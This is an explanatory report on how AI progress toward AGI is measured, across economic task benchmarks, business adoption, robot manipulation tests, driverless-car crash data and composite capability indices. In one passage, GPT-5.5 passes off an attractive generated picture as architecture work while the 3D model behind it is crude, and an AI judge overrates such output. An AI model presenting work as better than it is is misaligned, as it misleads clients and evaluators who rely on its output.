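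Some of the increase came from better test conditions. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The agents in the July update had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. The new scores therefore better reflect what the models can do, but the increase overstates how fast the models themselves improved.

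A project that Fable 5 completes acceptably may still cost more than hiring a person. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. At that limit, the 240 attempts would have cost $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 successes, while the original clients paid about $600 per project on average. The true cost was probably lower, because the testers set the limit so that most attempts would not reach it. But a client would also have to pay someone to find the 38 good results.

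Judging whether a client would accept an AI's work can be difficult. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and found that it would have given GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the correct rate. The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so an AI judge can be good enough for ranking models even when it greatly overestimates how many projects a client would accept.

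### One model, two very different scores

Within a three-month period in 2026, GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals 84.9% of the time on GDPval and 6.3% of the time on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests are meant to measure economically valuable work and compare the AI's output with a professional's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Experts wrote them, based on their own work | Freelancers had completed them for clients |
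| Typical product | Report, spreadsheet or presentation | Video, 3D model, design or audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch (2025) | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Latest best score | 84.9% (April 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

The index's data suggest that project length doesn't explain the models' failures. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, the models' success rate stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. The models still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they finished some work in minutes that takes a person hours. This also limits what METR's time horizons can predict outside software, because they depend on the assumption that longer tasks are harder.

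The type of product explains more. Models are better with text than with images, sound and 3D objects, and the index consists mostly of projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening. Clutter matters too. In APEX-Agents, a third test that Brand and Burnham reviewed, an AI does banking, consulting and legal work in a file system full of irrelevant documents. Its tasks take experts only two hours on average, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. Clutter is not the only difference between the two tests, because APEX-Agents' designers also chose tasks that are hard for models.

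A simple calculation shows what the two scores mean for someone deciding whether to use the model. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a worker who lets the AI try first, checks the result and does the job personally if it isn't good enough. Let T be the time the job takes a person, c the time needed for checking and p the chance that the AI's work is acceptable. The expected time is c + (1 − p)T, which is less than T only if

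c < pT

Given GPT-5.5's scores, trying the AI first on a seven-hour GDPval task saves time if checking its work takes less than about 5.9 hours. On an 11.5-hour freelance project, checking must take less than 43 minutes, or less than about 1 hour 50 minutes with Fable 5. These limits assume that the worker always recognises bad work and can't reuse any of it.

Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores on these tests would not mean AI could do whole jobs. They expect people to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. That view fits the results of Epoch AI's trial of six models on its own staff's work, in which none met the group's standard.

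### How many businesses use AI

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Both figures are shares of businesses, so a company where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts as much as one that has reorganised every department around AI.

Profits are a stricter test than use. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, no more than in the previous survey. This is higher than the Census Bureau's figure for use because McKinsey surveys a different group of companies, so the two figures shouldn't be combined. The 37% also depends on managers' guesses about what their profits would have been without AI.

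Profit can also understate the gains from AI. If one accounting firm halves its costs with AI, its profit rises. If its competitors do the same and they all cut their prices, customers get most of the benefit and profits may return to where they started. A flat 37% is therefore evidence that companies are not yet earning much more from AI, but weaker evidence that AI isn't making work cheaper.

Freelancing is a useful place to look for early effects of AI because clients can change whom they hire from one project to the next. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was moving between types of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies have an interest in finding that AI complements freelancers. Projects that mention AI may also come from clients with more money, so the result doesn't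 show that AI has increased freelance work overall.

### Data centres and productivity

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because building data centres is itself economic activity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that data centre construction had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%.

That is surprisingly little for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in US history. The effect is small because most of the money pays for imports, and GDP counts only domestic production. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $70 million of that goes on foreign chips, US production rises by only $30 million. Furman also considered the stock market boom that came with the construction, and together the two have raised GDP by about 0.6%.

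Neither effect depends on what the AI can do. A construction crew adds the same amount to GDP whether the finished building runs a capable model or a useless one. Productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work, would show economic impact in the sense relevant to AGI, and Furman calls the signs of a gain there "debatable and not large". The whole 0.6% is mostly a measure of investors' expectations rather than AI's abilities.

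### More code than software

AI agents have made the most progress in software, so it should be one of the first fields where better tools lead to more output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

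A bottleneck could produce this pattern. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 36 go into writing code and 64 into deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%), the coding takes about 13 hours. The whole release then takes about 77 hours, so a team can produce 30% more releases in the same time. Even if coding took no time, the gain would be only 56%.

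These hours are invented, and other explanations are possible. Programmers may be writing more code for each release, or starting projects they never finish. The downloads suggest that demand is also a limit, because people have only so much use for new software. Whatever the cause, a measure of coding activity would have shown output nearly tripling while the number of finished products rose by less than a third.

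### AGI defined by money

Some definitions of AGI use a financial threshold instead of tests of ability. The best known is one that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on in 2023, which METR traces to a TechCrunch report of December 2024. Under this definition, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's newest technology once that happened, and the dollar threshold made it harder for OpenAI to end that access just by declaring that it had reached AGI.

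Under the reported wording, systems must be able to generate the profit but need not have earned it yet. This makes the criterion somewhat closer to a measure of ability, but also harder to check, since anyone applying it before the profit is earned would have to forecast prices, costs and competition.

In October 2025 the two companies announced a different safeguard, under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement did not include a new definition of AGI, so it left open what the panel should measure.

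The growth definition, 10% a year for the world economy, comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Furman's 0.6% is far smaller, and it is a one-time addition to one country's economy. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether systems outperform people at most economically valuable work, regardless of what anyone earns from them. GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval doesn't establish that it meets that standard, because GDPval includes no physical work. People had also already turned every task into a clear, complete request, so the test falls short of measuring the "highly autonomous" work the charter describes.

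### Is impact a property of the system?

The main objection to measuring AGI by its economic impact is that impact also depends on a system's surroundings, such as laws, prices and competition. If five companies release equally good systems, they may have to cut prices until none of them makes much profit, so a profit threshold could be hardest to reach when capable AI is most plentiful.

Timing is also a problem. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and call adoption and growth lagging indicators. On this view, weak productivity figures in 2026 mostly reflect how slowly organisations change, and are poor evidence of what that year's AI systems can do.

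Supporters of measuring economic impact reply that it captures what tests leave out. A business finds out whether the AI understands vague requests, can work with old software, and makes mistakes that cost more to fix than the work was worth. If a system scores far above professionals on a test but few people will pay for its work, the test may be missing something important. Developers can also train a model to do well on a known set of tasks, but training one to keep customers paying for work they don't need is much harder.

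Both arguments are sound. Worldwide economic growth of 10% a year would be very hard to explain without extremely capable AI. But weak growth has many possible explanations, so it is poor evidence that AI systems lack ability.

The evidence is better in software, where programmers don't need a licence and computing firms are among the heaviest users of AI. Law and slow adoption therefore can't easily explain why releases rose so much less than coding. Either AI is still bad at the rest of the work or companies haven't yet let it do that work. An experiment could test these explanations by giving some teams an agent with permission to review, test and release software as well as write it, and counting how many of the resulting products people still use a year later.

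## Measuring physical agency

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index cover only work that someone can deliver as a file. Nursing, plumbing and cooking need a body, and people disagree about whether a system must be able to do such work to qualify as AGI. Machines' physical abilities are uneven. Driverless cars now have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the cities where they operate, while robot arms are slow and often fail at delicate work or in unfamiliar surroundings.

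### Does general intelligence need a body?

Early ideas of a generally intelligent machine included physical skills. According to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare and "grease a car." The coffee test, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

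Some recent definitions keep this requirement. In *Toward Embodied AGI*, Wang and Sun (2025) require human-level skill at diverse, open-ended tasks in the real world. They set out five levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars, and place the field between the first and second. *Physical AI* (2026) also requires a system to work in different bodies without being redesigned for each task. Morris and colleagues' Levels of AGI, by contrast, rates systems on non-physical tasks and treats physical ability as an optional extra.

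The best-known argument for leaving physical ability out of measures of intelligence is that a paralysed person is no less intelligent. In their Nature commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) give the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They add that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, so requiring a body is a bias that critics apply only to machines.

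In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the commentary on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that the commentary defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, and argued that motor control is one of them. Will Conner thought the charge of bias was unfair, because people who think intelligence requires a body don't insist on a human one. In his view, they think intelligence involves adapting to feedback from one's surroundings, and Hawking, unlike a brain in a vat, had a body and did this.

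*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that leaving out physical tasks is a value judgement that ranks mental work above manual work. It also argues that physical tasks are no harder to turn into tests than mental ones.

Hawking's example shows that a person can be brilliant without being able to move, but not that controlling a body takes no intelligence. Paralysis is a physical limit, whereas a robot with two good arms that can't plug in a charger lacks the skill to use them. Testers can find out which problem a robot has by having people operate it. If they can do the task, the arms are good enough and the fault is in the software.

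Physical skill has been hard to automate. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and the reverse, a pattern now known as *Moravec's paradox*. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless to us, although they are very complex, because they evolved in animals over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is much more recent.

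A scarcity of training data is probably another reason. Language models learn from an enormous stock of existing text, but people usually have to record training examples for robots by steering a robot through the task.

### What robot tests measure

The basic measure is the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot finishes the task. Many tests also give partial credit, and those scores can differ greatly from the success rate. On the simulated tabletop tasks in *X2Real* (2026), the DreamZero system finished 4.85% of trials but had a progress score of 34. Partial credit helps researchers see where a robot gets stuck, but customers who need the task finished will care more about the success rate.

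Testers measure transfer by changing the task, the objects or the room. *LocoManiLab* (2026) tested 12 policies (programs that turn a robot's camera images and instructions into movements) on humanoid robot tasks that combine moving around with handling objects. The best policy on unseen tasks succeeded in 25.2% of trials, compared with 80.2% on tasks from its training. In unseen scenes, no policy averaged more than 15.5%. A successful demonstration in a familiar laboratory is therefore little evidence of how well a robot would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen.

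Another measure is the average time or distance between human interventions, which is hours worked or miles driven divided by the number of times a person had to step in. It matters because a robot that needs a person standing beside it saves little labour.

### Two tests of real robot arms

In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten policies on 18 real tasks, such as stacking bowls, hanging mugs and inserting tubes. They used three types of two-armed robot and provided 100 recorded demonstrations of each task for training. Each policy had ten trials per task, and three people scored the trials without knowing which policy they were watching.

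The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 23 of 180 trials (12.8%). It stacked bowls in six of ten attempts but never plugged in the charger. The other nine policies also failed to plug it in, in 90 attempts. Human experts, who controlled the robots by moving a matching arm, succeeded in every trial. Each had more than 1,500 hours of practice, so they don't represent typical people, but their success showed that the hardware could do the tasks.

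Four months later, a team at Apple instead gave control of a robot arm to Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model with no training on the tasks (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026, *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*). The model looked at camera images, wrote code to move the arm, checked the result and tried again if necessary. The team compared it with two specialist policies, which learn from robot data.

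| | RoboDojo | Bagherieh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| Robots | Three types, two arms each | One type, one arm |
| Tasks | 18 | 12 |
| Trials per system | 180 | 108 |
| π0.5 (specialist) | 12.8% | 27.8% |
| FLUX 3 Action (specialist) | – | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (general) | – | 96.3% |
| People operating the robot | 100% | – |

Claude did better mainly because it could work out what to do when the obvious movement failed. In one trial it had to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl lay upside down on a bin and was too wide to grip. Claude slid the plate against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate. The specialist policies often repeated an impossible grasp until time ran out. They also failed all nine trials of a task that required pushing four cubes into a row with a spatula, while Claude succeeded in all nine.

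Claude's 96.3% success rate comes with some caveats. Apple's team designed the tasks, and they were probably easier than RoboDojo's, since π0.5 did better on them. Each task had only nine trials, and a robot with a true success rate of 72% has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all nine. Claude could also restart the arm after a collision, whereas a collision that stopped the arm ended the trial for the specialist policies. Without restarts, Claude succeeded in 87.0% of trials, still almost twice the rate of the better specialist.

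Speed is a bigger problem. Claude's successful trials took 280 seconds on average, and the arm spent 211 of those waiting for the model to reason. Claude took 182 seconds to put a cube and a banana in a bowl, compared with 26 for π0.5, which also succeeded every time. The model can't reconsider a movement that is under way, so the tests mostly involved objects that stay still. Burnell and colleagues illustrate why speed matters with a self-driving car that identifies a hazard correctly but too late to avoid a crash.

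These figures suggest that Claude would need help roughly every two hours, or every 36 minutes if it could not restart the arm. This assumes that every trial takes 280 seconds and that a person has to step in after each failure.

### Simulated and real robots

Real trials are slow, and people have to reset the scene after each one, so most robot testing happens in simulation. RoboDojo also has 42 simulated tasks. In July, the best policy succeeded on these 8.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for expert human operators. By early November, the top entry on its public leaderboard had reached 68.9%.

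Bagherieh and colleagues found that Claude had a 26.4% success rate on these tasks without practice. After they let it practise each task up to 48 times and keep notes and code in a folder, its success rate on new layouts rose to 84.1%. That is above the human figure, but the team kept the best of five practice runs for each task. People are also less dexterous when steering a simulated robot through a virtual-reality headset than with their own hands.

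In another experiment, Claude attempted each task only once and carried its notes from one to the next. After the first ten tasks, its success rate on the final 12 rose from 24% to 47%. This is some of the best evidence that saved files can substitute for lasting memory.

The usual concern is that simulation overstates robots' abilities because it simplifies friction, contact and camera errors. Even in simulation, though, visual changes alone can make a policy fail. When RoboDojo varied the lighting, background and clutter, the leading policy's progress score on those tasks fell from 22.0 to 1.6.

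But simulated tests can also make robots look worse than they are. On RoboLab-120, another set of simulated tasks, Apple's team traced 135 of Claude's 206 failures to the test itself. Some objects were too heavy or awkward for the gripper, and the scoring program sometimes rejected correct results. Claude's success rate there was 82.8%, below its 96.3% on the real arm. These results don't measure the gap between simulation and reality, because neither team ran the same policy on the same tasks in both.

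### Driverless cars

Driving is the physical skill with the most evidence. Waymo, the robotaxi company, publishes its crash data and compares it with data for human drivers in the same areas. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the best outside check. It is a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
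|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes a person would report to police | – | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer | – |

Waymo's 95% reduction means about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The two analyses overlap in time and both depend on Waymo's own mileage figures. But the IIHS researchers read the federal crash reports themselves and decided which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. That sorting matters because people leave about half of all crashes unreported, while driverless-car companies long had to report even a scraped undercarriage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

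The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the human baseline. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix, even though its own crash rate is slightly higher in San Francisco. The reduction is larger there because human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as in Phoenix.

The comparison excludes motorways, covers only cities with little or no snow, and doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo hasn't driven enough miles for a reliable comparison of fatal crashes alone. The human baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the data show that Waymo's cars are safer than the existing mix of drivers, but not that they are safer than a sober, attentive driver. The data also don't show how other companies' cars perform, because Waymo is the only operator that publishes its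 driverless mileage.

Waymo's cars can also ask a remote worker for information in confusing situations. The company's safety data show a low crash rate, but they don't include how often the cars make these requests, so they can't be used to calculate the time between human interventions.

Even a perfect driving record would be evidence of only one skill in one kind of machine. Driving mostly requires avoiding contact, whereas a robot hand has to touch things with the right force in the right place. Waymo's results show that machines can be very reliable in the physical world, but they don't suggest that household robots will soon be as reliable.

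### What computer-based scores leave out

AI systems have done much better in mathematics. In July 2026, ten robot policies failed to plug in a charger in 100 attempts. In September, as the AGI Society noted, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and a stronger OpenAI model proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. This contrast fits Moravec's paradox, though it is between specialist robot software and the most capable general models. Apple's results suggest that the gap is smaller when a general model controls the robot, at least if nothing in the scene is moving.

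An index built only from computer-based tests gives physical ability a weight of zero. It could have risen throughout 2026 because of gains in mathematics and coding, even if robots had not improved at all. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) acknowledges that a system could score 95% on its cognitive measure and still lack motor control. Leaving out physical ability is acceptable if the index claims to measure only cognitive or computer-based work. But such an index can't show that a system meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, unless physical work is a small enough share of that work to ignore.

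An index that includes physical tasks should also make the results on them easy to see. Burnell and colleagues' "generation" faculty covers movement as well as writing, so a system that writes fluently but can't pick up a cup could still get a good percentile. The OECD, by contrast, rates manipulation and robotics on separate scales.

A computer-based index may still predict some physical abilities. With Apple's harness unchanged, success on RoboLab-120 rose from 35.2% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 82.8% with Opus 5.5, so the better general model was also much better at controlling a robot arm. But the robot could wait while the model reasoned. Catching a slipping glass also requires fast reactions, and a higher mathematics score is not evidence of those.

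## How many scores are turned into one number

The best-known composite indices of AI ability use either a weighted average or a latent-trait model. In a weighted average, each test counts for a fixed share of the total, as in a course grade. A latent-trait model assumes that one hidden ability lies behind all the scores and estimates it from whichever tests each system has taken. Artificial Analysis publishes both a weighted average, the Intelligence Index, and a newer latent-trait index, the Progress Index.

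### A weighted average

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index combines nine benchmarks in four categories, and each category makes up a quarter of the total.

| Category | Benchmark | What the model does | Weight | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Multi-week business projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
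| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business apps | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks on a command line | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
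| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions: 10% for accuracy, 5% for not making up answers | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. (Astra's earlier score of 61 came from a version of the composite score that used different tests.) Kimi K3.1 Pro led on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but scored 46 overall.

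An average needs every result on the same scale. Most of the benchmarks already give percentages, but AA-Briefcase gives an Elo rating, which has no maximum. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains how the firm converts it:

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes 0.656, or 65.6 points out of 100. The firm chose to subtract 500 from the rating and divide by 2,000. If it divided by 1,500 instead, every gap between models on AA-Briefcase would be a third wider. That would affect the ranking as much as raising the benchmark's weight from 15% to 20% and leaving the other weights alone.

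The index also treats a one-point gain on GDP.pdf as worth the same as one on AutomationBench-AA, although the two are scored differently. GDP.pdf counts an answer only if it meets all of a task's criteria, and the best score at launch was 33%. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit unless the model breaks a rule, and the best score at launch was 78%.

### How the weights pick the winner

Artificial Analysis published both leading models' scores on four of the nine benchmarks.

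| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46 | 42 | Opus +4 |
| HLE-Diamond | 68 | 64 | Opus +4 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59 | 63 | Astra +4 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61 | 72 | Astra +11 |
| Plain average | 58.5 | 60.3 | Astra +1.8 |

Let w be the share of the weight that FrontierCode and HLE-Diamond carry together, and split the rest equally between the two science benchmarks. Opus gains 4 points on the first pair and loses an average of 7.5 on the second, so it leads only if

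4w > 7.5(1 − w)

which means that w must be more than about 65%. A software company might well choose such weights, and a physics laboratory almost certainly wouldn't.

These four benchmarks make up half of the actual index, and FrontierCode and HLE-Diamond together make up a quarter of it. With those weights, Astra leads on the four by 58.7 to 57.3, so Opus's overall lead must come from the other five benchmarks. However, Astra's CritPt score comes from a lower effort setting than its other three scores. If it scored less than 65 on CritPt at maximum effort, Opus would lead on these four benchmarks too.

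Some of the tests are also so small that a few problems could produce a one-point lead. The hard subset of CritPt has only 40 problems, each worth a quarter of a point on the whole index, so four of them could account for the gap between Opus and Astra.

No set of weights is correct for everyone. Artificial Analysis in effect accepts this by also publishing separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, each with its own weights. The general index leaves some things out, including price. Opus at maximum effort cost $10.04 per task, about eight times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored three points lower. At low effort, Opus cost $0.98 per task and scored 35.

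Average scores are hard to compare over long periods. A fair comparison requires testers to give both models the same benchmarks, but 2026 models have saturated many tests from 2023, and a 2023 model would score close to zero on today's tests. Latent-trait models are designed to solve this problem.

### A latent-trait model

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Examiners use it to compare students who took different exams, by estimating how hard each exam was as well as how able each student is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

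score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its index. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The S-shaped function σ turns the difference between them into an expected score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI is the first version of Chollet's grid puzzles.

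| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near 145 more sharply, but WeirdML is informative over a wider range.

Running the formula backwards turns a score p into a distance between the model and the benchmark:

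C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

| Score | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Index points from the benchmark, ARC-AGI | Index points from the benchmark, WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | −1 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 88% | 2 | 9.5 | 24.9 |

On either benchmark, going from 50% to 88% counts as twice as large an improvement as going from 27% to 50%, although it is only 1.65 times as large in percentage points (38 against 23). The curve is so flat near the maximum that going from 98% to 99% implies about 18 times as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 51%. Small errors in such scores could therefore imply large differences in capability, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

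An index value isn't a success rate. In the data published with Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini at medium effort has a value of about 142. It scored 78% on a set of competition-style mathematics problems and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

### Joining tests that different models took

Suppose an older model has taken only an easy benchmark, a newer model has taken only a hard one, and a third model, released between them, has taken both. To keep the arithmetic simple, let both slopes equal 1.

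| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 27% | – |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% |
| Newer model | – | 73% |

On the easy benchmark, the older model is 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty and the middle model is 2 units above it, so the middle model is 3 units more capable. On the hard benchmark, the middle model is 1 unit below and the newer model is 1 unit above, so the newer model is 2 units more capable. The newer model is therefore 5 units more capable than the older one, even though they share no test. This also puts both benchmarks on one scale, where the hard one is 3 units more difficult than the easy one.

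With real data the links disagree slightly, so a computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the study, and some of its staff were co-authors. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores and the assumed curve.

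There are currently 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Nobody weights them by hand, but the choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing the questions. They also think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. When they repeatedly left out a random part of it, the estimated rate of progress stayed fairly stable, with a median of 0.54 units a year and a range of 0.43 to 0.64 in 95% of the trials. This shows that no small group of benchmarks drives the trend, but it can't correct for a subject missing from the whole collection.

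The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Researchers can test this by checking whether models that score higher on one benchmark also tend to score higher on others. Some researchers prefer formulas that give each model several numbers, one for each separate skill.

The scores don't determine where zero is or how large a unit is. If you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, the differences between them stay the same, and so do the predictions. The predictions also stay the same if you double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving a benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.6. Epoch AI now fixes it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A model with an index of 150 is therefore not 15% more capable than one with 130, just as 20°C isn't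 twice as hot as 10°C.

### What a point means

An *ordinal scale* gives only an order, like places in a race, which show who finished ahead of whom but not by how much. On an *interval scale*, such as degrees Celsius, a one-point difference means the same amount anywhere on the scale. Saying that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down requires an interval scale, because it compares the size of recent gains with the size of earlier ones.

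Epoch AI treats its index as an interval scale. According to its *FAQ*, a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, disagrees. Lewis accepts that the index puts models in roughly the right order, but argues that the distances between them come from the assumed curve. For example, the gap between scores of 50% and 88% is twice as large on the index as the gap between 27% and 50% only because of that curve.

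Ho and colleagues' own results support this. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data just as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4%. With the straight line, the two gaps have a ratio of 1.65 instead of 2, and the data can't show which ratio is right.

Lewis considers this choice of curve a fairly minor problem, since it changes the spacing between neighbouring models more than the overall picture. He is more concerned about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and steepness. Coding tests and physics questions may have curves of different shapes. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the scores would still rank the models but would no longer determine the distances between them.

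Even a perfect interval scale would only measure how well models answer benchmark questions, which isn't quite what people want to know. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would say they are 50% better. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests showing how much models have improved by putting samples of their work side by side.

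### Why one graph is straight and the other curves upward

The Epoch index has risen roughly in a straight line, with a bend in 2024, while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis argues that the two graphs show essentially the same progress on different scales, even though one looks like steady improvement and the other like an explosion.

METR's logistic curve has the same form as Epoch AI's, because it can be rewritten as

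p = σ(s(ln H − ln t))

The logarithm of the human time, t, replaces difficulty, and the logarithm of the time horizon, H, replaces capability. Adding a fixed amount to capability therefore multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. Ho and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the two measures, and capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

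Suppose the index rises by 15 points a year, starting from a model with a one-hour horizon.

| | Start | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 130 | 135 | 140 | 145 |
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |

The index gains 5 points in each period, while the horizon gains one hour, then two, then four. Results from a single benchmark, WeirdML, have shown the same difference. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's creator, converts the results into time horizons and finds that they doubled about every five months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. When Epoch AI built an index from WeirdML results, a straight line fitted best.

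Lewis suggests that the exponential may reflect something about people more than about AI. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder for that person. He expects he would need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer far faster, but this wouldn't make the student hundreds of times better at mathematics in any ordinary sense.

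He also points out that treating hours as units of capability has the odd consequence that one minor update would count as a greater advance than the entire earlier history of AI. By METR's corrected figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so the update added 426 minutes, more than all earlier progress combined.

This is a good argument against using hours to measure ability in general, but not against using them for other purposes. A manager deciding which jobs to give to an agent cares about hours of work, and for that purpose going from five hours to twelve is a bigger change than going from one minute to two. The index has no such natural use, so it is harder to say how much another 5 points would matter.

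### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the capabilities of the best models over time, with the date where the slope changed estimated from the data. That date was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterward, or 1.95 times as fast. On the current scale, the rate increased from about 8 points a year to about 15, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*.

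When Ho and colleagues tried the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The result on real data also fell just short of the twofold increase they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. They recommend using the method alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

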